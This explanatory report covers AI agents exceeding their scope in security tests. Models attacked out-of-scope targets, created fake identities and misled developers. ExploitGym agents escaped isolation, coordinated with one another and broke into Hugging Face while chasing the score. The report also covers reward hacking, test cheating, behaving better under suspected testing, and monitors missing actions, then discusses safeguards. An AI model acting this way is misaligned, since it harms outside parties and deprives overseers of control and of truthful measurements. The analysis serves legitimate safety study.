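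Claude Opus 5.5, the seventh model tested, never attacked. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that this was partly because it more often recognised that it might be in a test. AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models did better because of this awareness or because of better training, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The answer matters because a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test offers little protection in real use.

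Anthropic says its internal systems would have flagged the GitHub attack immediately, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. But in the earlier package incident, one of Anthropic's monitors flagged almost none of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's excuses. AISI is sharing the transcripts with METR, which is to review the case independently of AISI and Anthropic.

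### GPT-6 Astra in a simulated version

Before GPT-6 Astra's public release, AISI tested whether the new model would repeat the behaviour. It described the test in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (28 September 2026). The filters were off again, but this time language models simulated the network, the internet and the people on it, so the agents could not harm anyone. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* adds that Astra first received a summary of earlier failed attempts.

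Astra completed a supply-chain attack on out-of-scope targets in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to post comments arguing against accurate security reviews.

AISI then changed the prompt to explicitly limit the scope to a list of local systems. Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target. These attacks are harder to blame on the operators, because the prompt now stated the limit that AISI had left out in July.

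Astra often asked for permission before it attacked, which neither of the older models did. It received an automated reply to use its best judgement and sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Asking was right, but the reply left the decision to the model. If nobody is available to answer an agent's request, a fixed refusal would be safer.

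The 29.2% rate applies only to these simulated conditions. It isn't comparable with Mythos 5's 9 runs in 43, because an agent that starts with a list of failures has no easy routes left, and because most of those 9 runs involved lesser actions than a full supply-chain attack. The starting point seems to matter a good deal, and a model that would rarely begin an attack may still finish one already under way. GPT-5.5 completed no attacks in September, but it frequently continued the attack in Järviniemi and colleagues' replays, which began just before the malicious code was inserted.

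AISI says the main limitation of its results is that Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed it was in a simulation, so the true rate could be higher or lower. After reviewing the transcripts and earlier incidents, AISI concluded only that the model could possibly attempt the same thing outside a simulation. For the same reason, Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of a fault even when the model says its surroundings are simulated.

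### Checking that a task can be solved as intended

AISI is adding checks that each task is correctly specified and that an agent can solve it by the intended route. Testing the range alone would not have revealed the fault in July, which was a mismatch between the range and its prompt. Someone has to attempt the exercise exactly as an agent will receive it, with the same instructions, tools and network permissions, and repeat this whenever any of them changes. Recording which version of the prompt belongs to which range would have caught this mistake with less work.

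Even a perfect check that tasks are solvable can't keep every agent within scope. An agent may be unable to complete a solvable task and then go beyond its scope, as it might with an impossible one. The check also doesn't explain the July runs in which agents had the right instructions, and it wouldn't have prevented them. Operators therefore also need to give agents an acceptable way to stop and report that they are stuck.

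AISI now requires teams to justify internet access for each evaluation. It is also building finer network controls and monitoring that can block an out-of-scope action as it happens, so that it does not have to rely on the wording of its prompts. It says containment should not depend on the model choosing to respect its boundaries. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, would put monitoring first. He told Scientific American that the recent incidents at several organisations had different causes, but that in each case nobody was watching the agents.

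Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a configuration error in a later AISI exercise gave both models more initial access to the simulated network than the researchers had intended. Both completed every uninterrupted run, but the easier start makes that result harder to interpret. The models had no internet access, so this time the error could not expose anyone outside the test.

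## OpenAI agents that worked for the score

Two weeks before AISI's agents went beyond their scope, agents in an OpenAI test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI had told its agents which method they could use, whereas AISI had left an important limit unstated. But OpenAI's scorer never checked whether the agents had used that method.

### What the test was for and what its scorer accepted

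The test, ExploitGym, contains 898 tasks. Each one gives an agent software with a specified vulnerability, which the agent must exploit to retrieve a hidden flag. OpenAI explains in its technical report on the incident that the test should measure whether a model can discover and exploit vulnerabilities itself, so getting the answer another way defeats the purpose. The results help OpenAI decide which safeguards a model needs before release.

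Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and reasoning. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the instructions allowed the agents to exploit only the specified vulnerability and warned that any other approach would fail, although the scorer checked only the flag.

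Within hours, some agents had worked out how to obtain flags without exploiting the software. They could have submitted them for full marks, but they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and expected the scorer to also check how they got the flags.

| What the agent submits | What OpenAI wanted | OpenAI's scorer | The scorer the agents expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag obtained through the specified vulnerability | Pass | Pass | Pass |
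| Flag obtained another way | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Flag obtained another way but disguised as a proper solution | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| No flag, but a correct report that the task is impossible | Acceptable | Fail | Fail |

The agents put much of their joint effort into finding a disguise they didn't need. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), all of it brought "no improvement on evaluation score".

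The agents had therefore misread the scorer. Correcting that belief would probably have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, since an agent that already has an acceptable flag has little reason to keep looking. But the agents would still have submitted answers obtained in a way their instructions ruled out, which would have inflated OpenAI's measurement of its models' skill.

The measurement may already have been inflated. No OpenAI model had produced a correct answer for 198 of the tasks (22%), but ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the tasks, or about 270–360, are impossible by the intended method. If they are right, models had earned credit for at least 70 tasks that cannot be solved that way.

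### The attack and its effects

OpenAI started the runs on 7 July with tens of thousands of agents. It intended them to work separately and without internet access, but some got around the controls, found one another and shared what they learned. About 1,200 agents joined these exchanges, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

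OpenAI says the agents ran commands on 41 of the production systems that process Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials. The company found no tampering with public models or datasets. It rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced credentials and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. At the time, it did not know whose model was responsible, and OpenAI made the connection only on 20 July.

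*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed to be linked to ExploitGym or CyberGym, a similar test. An intruder looking for something to sell would probably have chosen other data.

### Why the agents joined

Agents tried to learn how the scorer worked from records of other ExploitGym runs stored on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of other attempts. About 60 mainly aimed to understand the scorer, and about 30 to find solutions or records.

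These numbers are rough. The investigators did not check the classifications in detail, and the classifying agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. OpenAI's technical report emphasizes the search for solutions more. The two accounts differ less than they seem to, because most agents pursued both aims and either could have helped them pass.

Agents had motives besides earning a passing score for themselves, and 21 of the 100 acted partly to help other agents. Some agents ended their own runs early so that others could learn how the scorer treated a submission. One of them had a large budget left and worried about giving up its chance, but decided that its score was probably lost anyway. OpenAI had trained its models to work in teams when given a tool for teamwork, and believes this habit spread to agents that were supposed to work alone.

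### Did the agents know they were out of bounds?

On 29 July, before OpenAI and METR had published their findings, Fortune (2026) suggested that the models may not have considered the work cheating. It quoted a Hugging Face employee, Adrien Carreira, who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. On this reading, the agents misunderstood what their task allowed.

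Many of the agents recognized in their reasoning that they were not authorized to attack Hugging Face. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," referring to Hugging Face's infrastructure. Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, then added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." In samples of 10 to 30 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found no agent that had concluded that hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of the task. A few agents refused to take part. Others took part but objected to particular steps. One vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it would be social engineering, which means manipulating a person to gain access.

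The misunderstanding theory fits some cases. One agent paused because its operators had asked it to attack only its assigned target. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and carried on. Telling the first agent that other agents could not authorise anything might have stopped it, but it would not have stopped agents that went ahead knowing they had no permission.

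At least some of OpenAI's agents described Hugging Face as a real outside service and attacked it anyway. The evidence of a knowing attack is stronger here than in Anthropic's package incident, where Mythos 5 had wrongly concluded that the public registry was simulated. Nobody can say how many of the 700 agents knew Hugging Face was real, because the samples were small and an agent's written reasoning may not reveal what drives it.

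### How rewards for results can teach cheating

When reinforcement learning rewards only the final result, it makes every action in a successful run more likely, including any that broke the rules. The earlier simulated defenders learned from penalties that left out some of the harm they did, while a reward based only on capturing a flag doesn't account for the agent's method at all.

Suppose an agent cheats in a share *x* of its attempts. An honest attempt earns the reward with probability *h*, and a cheating attempt with probability *c*. If training reproduces each kind of attempt in proportion to the reward it earned, the share of cheating in the next round is:

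*x*′ = *xc* / (*xc* + (1 − *x*)*h*)

On a hard task, *h* might be 2% and *c* 50%. An agent that at first cheats in 1% of attempts would cheat in 20% after one round and 86% after two. Real training takes much smaller steps, but it still makes cheating more common whenever cheating succeeds more often than honest work.

Catching most of the cheats may not be enough. If the scorer detects and rejects 90% of them, *c* falls to 5%, which is still above 2%, so cheating continues to spread. The scorer would have to catch more than 96% to reverse this. On an impossible task, *h* is zero and every rewarded attempt is an undetected cheat. Better detection slows the learning there but can't reverse it unless the agent can also earn some reward by admitting that the task is impossible.

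### What is known about the cause

OpenAI found examples of agents working for the score in its training records. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it into its answer and earned a reward. Another had to make a social media post show a particular update time, but the page had no setting for that. The agent took control of the machine it was using, changed the time and also earned a reward. OpenAI also found that such out-of-bounds probing became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model behind the attack.

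OpenAI has documented that its training sometimes rewarded such behaviour, though METR's investigators did not examine the training. OpenAI says only that those rewards "may have contributed" to the attack, so it is an inference that they led to it. The increase could also have come partly from the models' growing skill, because a more capable model finds more openings. A better test would be to train a similar model without rewarding cheating and see whether it behaves differently. METR wants outside investigators to have enough access to run such experiments, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

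There is stronger evidence that impossible tasks contributed. Of the tasks the agents discussed with one another, 93% were among the 198 that no model had solved. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. OpenAI also found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the exchanges. It had let some agents reason far more than its public products allow, to measure the most its models could do.

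### When cheating spoils the measurement

METR had run into the same problem a month earlier. It measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long people need for tasks that the model can complete half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR (2026) reported in June that GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected cheating rate than any public model it had evaluated with the same basic agent software. Sol exploited bugs in the test environment and extracted hidden solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

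The estimate depends almost entirely on what METR does with those attempts, as figures reported by R&D World show:

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | about 71 hours (confidence interval 13 to 11,400) |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours |

METR does not consider any of these estimates robust. Counting cheating as failure may understate what Sol can do, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success gives Sol credit for writing a program when it only found a hidden answer. Leaving the attempts out discards data from several of the longest tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, and better statistics can't narrow that range because nobody observed what Sol would have done without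 cheating.

Other models besides Sol have this problem. According to The Decoder, METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026 documented 44 incidents at major developers in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, in some cases by faking results. The count doesn't show how often this happens, because the total number of runs isn't given.

ExploitGym's scores could be misleadingly high or low. Its scorer would have given full marks for a flag obtained without any exploitation, and no marks for breaking into a real company's production systems. Anyone using the score to choose safeguards would have missed that break-in, which was the most important thing the models did that week.

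### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI is expanding its use of graders that judge how an agent did a task as well as whether it finished. These graders reward a model for correctly identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. This adds the reward for honesty on an impossible task that was missing from the simple model above. If 90% of cheats were caught, honesty would score better than cheating once an honest report received slightly more than 5% of the reward for a solution.

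It is hard to decide when an agent deserves credit for reporting failure. If any such report earned 6% of the full score, an agent with a 2% chance of solving a hard but possible task would do better to give up. Anthropic had a similar worry about training Mythos 5 on impossible tasks. A grader therefore has to know which tasks are broken, and ExploitGym could only estimate how many of its own were. A grader that judges methods is also another proxy, and the July agents spent days trying to satisfy one they had only imagined.

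OpenAI is also building training tasks that teach agents to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents and to stay within their original permissions during long runs. It plans to set thresholds for intervening when bad behaviour appears during training, and to test models it never intends to release, such as the one that led the attack.

OpenAI's August reports give no results from the new training. OpenAI did report that models attacked out-of-scope infrastructure over 100 times less often in ExploitGym when it used the system prompt and surrounding software from its public products. This is encouraging, but the improvement came from better instructions and software around the model, and OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary. The figure also may not apply to the research model, because OpenAI had cut off access to it after the incident and told METR that its own researchers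 could not use it.

OpenAI said in August that it was already building many of its alignment advances into its next generation of models. But in AISI's simulated tests, GPT-6 Astra completed out-of-scope attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. The tests did not isolate the effect of the new training, but they provided no evidence that it had solved the problem.

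## Safeguards on automatic security actions

OpenAI hopes its new graders will change what agents pursue. Operators can also limit an agent so that its mistakes do less harm, whatever caused them. Each limit has a drawback, usually delays, more work for staff or missed attacks.

### Evidence before severe action

An agent can wait for independent evidence of an attack before taking severe action. Take the earlier example of a million events, 100 of them malicious, and a detector that catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of legitimate events. Suppose the agent adds a second detector with the same error rates and isolates a computer only if both raise an alarm. If their errors are independent, the pair catches 98 attacks and flags about one legitimate event. Precision rises from 9% to about 99%, but the pair misses one more attack than the first detector alone. If the second detector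 caught only 80% of attacks, the pair would miss 21 of the 100.

But the detectors' errors are often not independent. A bulk file migration renames thousands of files and writes heavily to the disk, so it can set off detectors for both. If a tenth of one detector's false alarms also set off the other, about 100 legitimate events trigger both detectors, and precision is only about 50%.

A quite different source, such as the calendar of approved changes, is a better check. Another good source is a honeytoken, a fake file or password that no legitimate user has reason to touch. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) recommends planting them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*. People who open a honeytoken are much more likely to be attackers than people who rename files.

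Confidence figures can also limit what an agent does, if they are calibrated. When an agent is calibrated, about 90% of the events it rates as 90% likely to be attacks really are attacks. Operators can check this by grouping past alarms by confidence and counting how many in each group were real attacks.

An agent with calibrated confidence can abstain and ask a person when it is unsure. Let *R* be the cost of a review, including any harm an attack does while the reviewer works, and assume for simplicity that the reviewer is always right. Review is cheaper than containment when (1 − *p*) × C_FP is more than *R*, and cheaper than holding back when *p* × C_FN is more than *R*. The agent should therefore abstain when:

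*R* / C_FN < *p* < 1 − *R* / C_FP

If a missed attack is as bad as 20 wrong containments and a review is a tenth as bad as one, the agent should abstain when the probability of an attack is between 0.5% and 90%. If a review is half as bad as a wrong containment, the range narrows to between 2.5% and 50%. A team with a long queue should use a higher *R*, the weight given to a review, because each new alarm waits longer.

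Canale's 0.9 confidence threshold for closing alerts, tested only in simulation, had mixed results. A confidence threshold also does little against a faulty update. In 2010, McAfee's scanner found an exact match for the bad signature in its update, so the result would have passed a confidence check.

### Limiting what one mistake can do

When an agent acts, it can start with a step that is easy to undo, such as asking a user for another proof of identity before locking the account, or slowing a server's traffic before cutting the connection. A legitimate user passes the identity check and carries on working. But an intruder who has stolen the user's phone as well as the password also passes it, and slowing traffic doesn't stop data theft, so the agent needs a rule for when to go further.

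A protected-asset list names the files, accounts and machines that the agent may not disable without approval. It should include the Windows system file svchost.exe, the servers that check passwords, and the channel through which the agent receives corrections. Intruders value the same machines, so when an alarm about one of them is real, waiting for approval gives the intruder more time. Somebody also has to update the list whenever the organisation adds an important server.

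A cap limits how many computers or accounts the agent may contain in a given period before it must stop and call someone. In the earlier example of 10,000 computers with independent errors, the agent would wrongly contain about 10 a day and very rarely more than 20, so a cap of 20 would hardly affect an ordinary day. The cap matters when many alarms have a common cause, such as a faulty update or a fast-spreading attack.

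### When 4,000 computers raise the alarm

Suppose a detector suddenly flags 4,000 of a network's 10,000 computers for ransomware. One policy isolates all 4,000 immediately. A capped policy isolates 20 chosen at random, then pauses for half an hour while analysts check them.

If the alarm is false, immediate isolation leads to 4,000 × 0.5 = 2,000 lost hours of work, assuming that the analysts find the mistake just as quickly and can reconnect every computer with one command. The capped policy leads to 10 lost hours. The difference is far greater if the isolated computers can't receive the command. With 20 technicians who each need half an hour per computer, repairs take 12.5 working days. The average computer waits about 50 working hours, for a total of about 200,000 lost hours.

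If the attack is real, the pause leaves the other 3,980 computers connected for an extra half hour. Suppose the ransomware ruins 10% of them in that time, and 20 hours of work are lost for each ruined computer. The pause then leads to a loss of 398 × 20, or about 8,000 hours.

Let *S* be the hours the cap saves if the alarm is false and *D* the hours it loses if the attack is real. Immediate isolation is better when the probability of a real attack is above *S* / (*S* + *D*). With remote reconnection, that is 1,990 / (1,990 + 7,960), or 20%. The result depends heavily on how fast the ransomware works and how easily people can undo the isolation:

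| Connected computers ruined during the pause | Hours lost by pausing if the attack is real | Threshold for isolating all at once, with remote reconnection | Threshold if technicians must visit each computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 800 | 71% | 99.6% |
| 10% | about 8,000 | 20% | 96% |
| 90% | about 72,000 | 3% | 74% |

These hours are assumptions, and they leave out any spread to the 6,000 computers that the detector did not flag. Including that spread would favour immediate isolation. The probability of a real attack is also hard to estimate, although alarms that begin just after an update point to a bad signature.

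If analysts checked 20 of the 4,000 flagged computers at random and found them all clean, a mass infection would be very unlikely. If half the flagged computers were infected, the chance of picking 20 clean ones would be about one in a million. The sample could still miss a small attack. If 200 of the 4,000 were infected, all 20 would be clean 36% of the time. Clean results therefore justify withdrawing the suspect rule and scanning again with other rules, but not dismissing every alarm.

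During the pause, the agent can also help protect the other 6,000 computers. For example, it could block connections between office computers, which ransomware often uses to spread, while leaving email and the web working. This would not save an infected machine, but it would disrupt work much less than isolating all 6,000.

### Trials, staged release and rollback

Operators can run a new agent in shadow mode, where it records the actions it would have taken but cannot take them. Microsoft's audit mode works this way, and it protected computers that used it from the 2023 Defender error.

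A trial in shadow mode is good at revealing routine errors but likely to miss rare ones. If the agent would have isolated the backup server every Sunday night, a month-long trial would reveal the error four times. Jason estimates that McAfee released one disastrous update in roughly 1,500, so a 30-day trial with daily updates would have had about a 2% chance of including it. Shadow mode also can't show how users or intruders would react to containment, and the organisation goes without the agent's protection until the trial ends.

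Staged release reduces the damage from an error that the trial missed. The vendor might send an update to 100 computers and wait before sending it to the other 9,900, so that a fault that disables every computer it reaches disables only 100. But if the fault affects only the 1% of computers with a particular configuration, a random 100 will include at least one of them only 63% of the time. Choosing the 100 to cover every common configuration works better. The drawback of staged release is that the computers still waiting lack the new protection, which they may need urgently if an attack is already spreading.

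Rollback means returning a system to its earlier state, and an organisation only knows it works after trying it. A realistic test would isolate some computers and then restore them through the channels that would still be available in an emergency. Many of McAfee's customers in 2010 could not use the network to restore their computers. Drills take staff time and interrupt work, and rollback can't recover lost time or undo an intruder's copying of data.

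### SecODD's operating conditions

Kang and colleagues combine many of these safeguards in SecODD. They borrow the idea of an operational design domain from self-driving cars, where it means the conditions in which a car may drive itself. A security agent's domain specifies which assets it may act on, when, with what data at stake and by which responses. They give an example for a company:

| | Within the agent's authority | Outside it |
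|---|---|---|
| Assets | Non-production computers, sandboxed accounts | Production access roles, customer-facing services |
| Time | Supervised normal operation, approved quiet periods | Maintenance, migration, deployment, change freezes |
| Data | Public, internal and low-sensitivity data | Sensitive personal data, trade secrets |
| Responses | Observe, alert, slow traffic, isolate one computer | Revoke credentials across the whole organisation, change policies across several organisations |

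If information about planned changes is missing or out of date, the agent may propose actions but not take them. Its permissions can also expand in an emergency. For example, the agent could temporarily gain permission to isolate a production server if there are strong signs of ransomware and recent proof that the system has not been tampered with.

One of SecODD's four engineering requirements is a log that the agent cannot alter. It records the alerts the agent received, its confidence, its model version and the commands it ran. In Kang and colleagues' example audit, at least 95% of the required records must be available after an incident. The log does not prevent harm by itself, but it gives investigators evidence of how the agent interpreted the alerts.

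Under the human control requirement, a qualified person must be able to understand an action and override it within a set time, and two people must approve high-impact actions on accounts or customer-facing services. For rollback, every reversible action must have a rehearsed way to undo it, and every high-impact action must have a documented fallback. If a rehearsal fails or takes too long, the agent loses its authority until it passes a new test. An operator must also be able to halt the agent through at least two independent channels, and halting it must reduce its privileges.

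Kang and colleagues also propose a score for how far responsibility falls on the organisation that deployed the agent:

*L* = *α* × (action outside the domain) + *β* × (1 − *P*) + *γ* × (due-care conditions broken)

The expressions about the domain and due care each equal 1 if true and 0 if false. *P* is the probability that a qualified person could have overridden the action in time. Policymakers choose the weights *α*, *β* and *γ*. The score is for organising an investigation, not for calculating damages.

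Kang and colleagues apply the framework to two invented failures. In one, an agent mistakes an approved file migration for ransomware. The agent passes the checks on records, human control and rollback, but fails the one on its domain because nobody had entered the migration. They would require two independent signs of ransomware, and suspend the agent's authority if it kept making such errors on the same kind of critical machine.

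The other failure involves sign-in codes that depend on accurate clocks. After maintenance, the clocks drift and many users' codes fail. The agent mistakes this for an attack with stolen passwords and revokes credentials across the organisation. It fails on its domain and on human control, because it alerts people only after acting. It also had no cap to limit the damage. Kang and colleagues would not let the agent revoke credentials this widely by default. Whenever it detected a clock problem, it would fall back on milder steps, such as extra identity checks.

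The migration case shows that the categories can be hard to apply consistently. The agent froze the account of a critical service. Kang and colleagues elsewhere give this as an example of a high-impact action, but here they audit it under the rules for reversible actions. If they can classify the same action in two ways, companies will probably disagree about it too.

Nobody has shown that SecODD works on a live system. Kang and colleagues call their evaluation analytic, and its passes and failures come from the scenarios' assumptions. They say organisations would still have to set the thresholds and weights using data from shadow trials, drills and real incidents.

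### What official guidance recommends

SIEM platforms collect and analyse security logs, and SOAR platforms respond automatically by following written playbooks. The Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre worked with the US cybersecurity agency CISA and others on guidance for both, *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025). It warns that a badly configured SOAR platform may mistake normal behaviour for an attack, isolate the systems involved and disrupt services. It therefore describes automatic response as usually unsuitable for organisations that lack an experienced security team or an established SIEM platform.

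The guidance advises organisations to spend at least several weeks learning what normal activity looks like. But if an intruder is already present, the platform may learn to treat the intrusion as normal. The guidance also calls for regular tests of whether the platform responds to alerts as intended.

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, May 2026), co-written with agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, covers agents built on language models. It recommends that an agent stop and refer uncertain cases to a person, that its designers or operators, not the agent itself, decide when approval is necessary, and that organisations extend its autonomy in stages. It also advises using such agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, that would exclude an agent that isolates important servers, however good its safeguards.

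The NCSC's summary of the May guidance, reprinted by New Business, adds that before connecting an agent to real systems, an organisation should decide who can stop it. In August 2026, after several incidents with AI agents, the NCSC gave further interim advice, which it plans to replace with formal guidance. According to Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, the NCSC recommends trying agents during office hours before letting them run at night or at weekends. Operators should also be able to halt an agent immediately, which may mean cutting its access to the network and to the underlying model.

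In September, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published a framework for estimating how risky each defensive action is, so that organisations can automate the safest ones first. According to ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*, the safest actions often involve advising a person rather than changing a system directly. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, said more research was needed on how to prove that an action is low-risk. For example, before an agent blocks an unfamiliar connection, the organisation would need to show that it knows every route its customers use.

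These documents give advice without reporting results. Neither of the two from ASD's ACSC measures how much harm its safeguards prevent. The argument for caps, protected-asset lists and rehearsed rollback still relies mainly on arithmetic and on past failures that these safeguards might have limited.

### Does caution help the attacker?

Most of these safeguards can slow an agent down, while attackers are getting faster. AI is making attacks "easier, faster, and cheaper to execute", according to the NCSC's annual report to August 2026, as reported in ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. Attackers now use automated tools such as ARTEX, which began as legitimate software for testing defences. Chismon calls it an "inconvenient truth" that automated defence might struggle to keep up, because defenders must avoid breaking the systems they protect.

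This objection is strong where damage happens quickly. In the example, if ransomware would ruin 90% of the connected computers within half an hour, a 3% chance of a real attack justifies isolating them all, provided they are easy to reconnect. A fixed cap of 20 would be a mistake in that case.

But some safeguards allow an agent to act sooner. Being able to reconnect computers remotely lowers the threshold in that case from 74% to 3%. Shadow trials and rollback drills happen before an attack, so they don't delay the response. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the NCSC also says that tools like ARTEX mostly exploit basic weaknesses, such as default passwords and misconfigured systems. Organisations can fix many of these without giving an agent the power to contain attacks.

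Acting fast can also do damage. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, the US Federal Aviation Administration, the National Security Agency and several large companies. Entrepreneur's *A Wave of Tech Outages Hit 450 Million People in 6 Days*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that most involved a system upgrade that went wrong. AI tools had been finding software flaws much faster, and Microsoft had fixed about 1,400 in one monthly update, up from about 170 a year earlier. If each fix had an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of breaking something important, the chance of at least one failure would be 16% with 170 fixes and 75% with 1,400.

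The link between hurried patching and the outages is plausible but not established for all of them. Mark Warner, vice chair of the US Senate's intelligence committee, blamed the pressure to fix flaws immediately, according to Singh's *US tech outages linked to rush to fix AI-detected software vulnerabilities*. Anne Neuberger, a former US security official, said only that she suspected multiple patches had caused the NSA's problem. The NSA cited scheduled maintenance, Microsoft blamed its servers, and the FAA blamed old equipment. The outages are evidence of a broader risk, that many well-meant security changes in quick succession can take down the service they are supposed to protect. They weren't errors by security agents, so they can't be used to estimate how often agents misread data.

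The Cato Institute, a think tank that opposes heavy regulation of AI, also found no single cause. It argues that leaving the flaws unpatched could have led to worse outages. In October, many websites went offline to fix a flaw in the programming language PHP because their owners considered an attack the greater danger.

Organisations may not need to fix every flaw at the same speed. Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities* reports that more than 40,000 flaws received official identifiers in 2025, while CISA added about 400 that attackers had newly exploited to its catalogue. Fixing those first would leave more time to test fixes for the rest, although nobody can know exactly which flaws attackers will choose.

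### Provoking an agent to block the innocent

An attacker who knows how an agent responds can trigger responses that harm the people it protects. If the agent locks an account after five wrong passwords, anyone who knows a user's username can lock that user out. Locking 10,000 accounts would take 50,000 attempts, or about 83 minutes at ten attempts a second. If a protocol doesn't verify the sender's address, an attacker can send hostile traffic that appears to come from a supplier, causing the agent to block the supplier. An attacker can also use an internet address shared by thousands of ordinary customers, so that blocking the address blocks them too.

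When an attacker provokes an automatic block, the agent can be right that an attack is under way but wrong about who is responsible. A more sensitive detector may make this worse, because it gives the attacker more ways to trigger a block. In its guidance on agentic AI, ASD's ACSC warns that crafted inputs can cause dangerous errors in security systems, but it doesn't describe a real case of provoked blocking. The nearest experimental evidence comes from Barnes's simulations with planted text.

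An attacker gains less from provoking an agent if its response is mild. When someone enters a series of wrong passwords, for example, the agent can slow down attempts from that source or ask for another proof of identity, so the real user can still sign in. A protected-asset list can prevent the agent from blocking an essential supplier. A cap can limit how many people it locks out, but an attacker could use up the cap with fake alarms and begin the real attack once the agent has paused. The agent should therefore alert a person as soon as it reaches the cap, and operators could reserve part of the cap for alarms supported by independent evidence.

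### Agents with a wrong objective

Independent evidence and calibrated confidence improve an agent's beliefs but do little to fix a bad goal. ASD's ACSC gives the example of an agent that is told to maximise a system's uptime and disables security updates to avoid restarts. The agent has the facts right, so a second detector would have no error to correct, and no uncertainty would prompt the agent to consult a person.

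Caps and protected-asset lists limit an agent's actions regardless of what it concludes, as long as separate software enforces them. Turner reports that the NCSC warns operators not to rely on written instructions alone. Even an enforced cap may only slow the agent down. With a cap of 20 computers every half hour, an agent rewarded for isolating computers could isolate 960 a day, almost a tenth of the network in the example. If the cap covered only computers, the agent could start locking accounts. A protected-asset list would protect the security updates only if it included the update settings.

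Rollback would turn the updates back on, but the agent could disable them again the next day for the same reason. A lasting fix requires a better reward, a clearly stated scope, or a task the agent can complete within its limits. Human approval can stop a harmful action if the reviewer checks both that the alarm is real and that the action is worthwhile.

Asking the same question makes a shadow trial more useful. Reviewers who check only the agent's labels could give a perfect score to an agent that correctly identifies a minor infection and then proposes shutting down a hospital ward's computers. But a good trial result does not prove that the agent has a good objective, because agents may behave differently during evaluation, as ASD's ACSC also warns.

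When an agent keeps reaching its cap after release, operators have another chance to find the fault. If analysts find that most of the isolated computers are clean, the detector probably needs correcting. If the computers are infected but the infections are too minor to justify the interruption, the problem is more likely the score.
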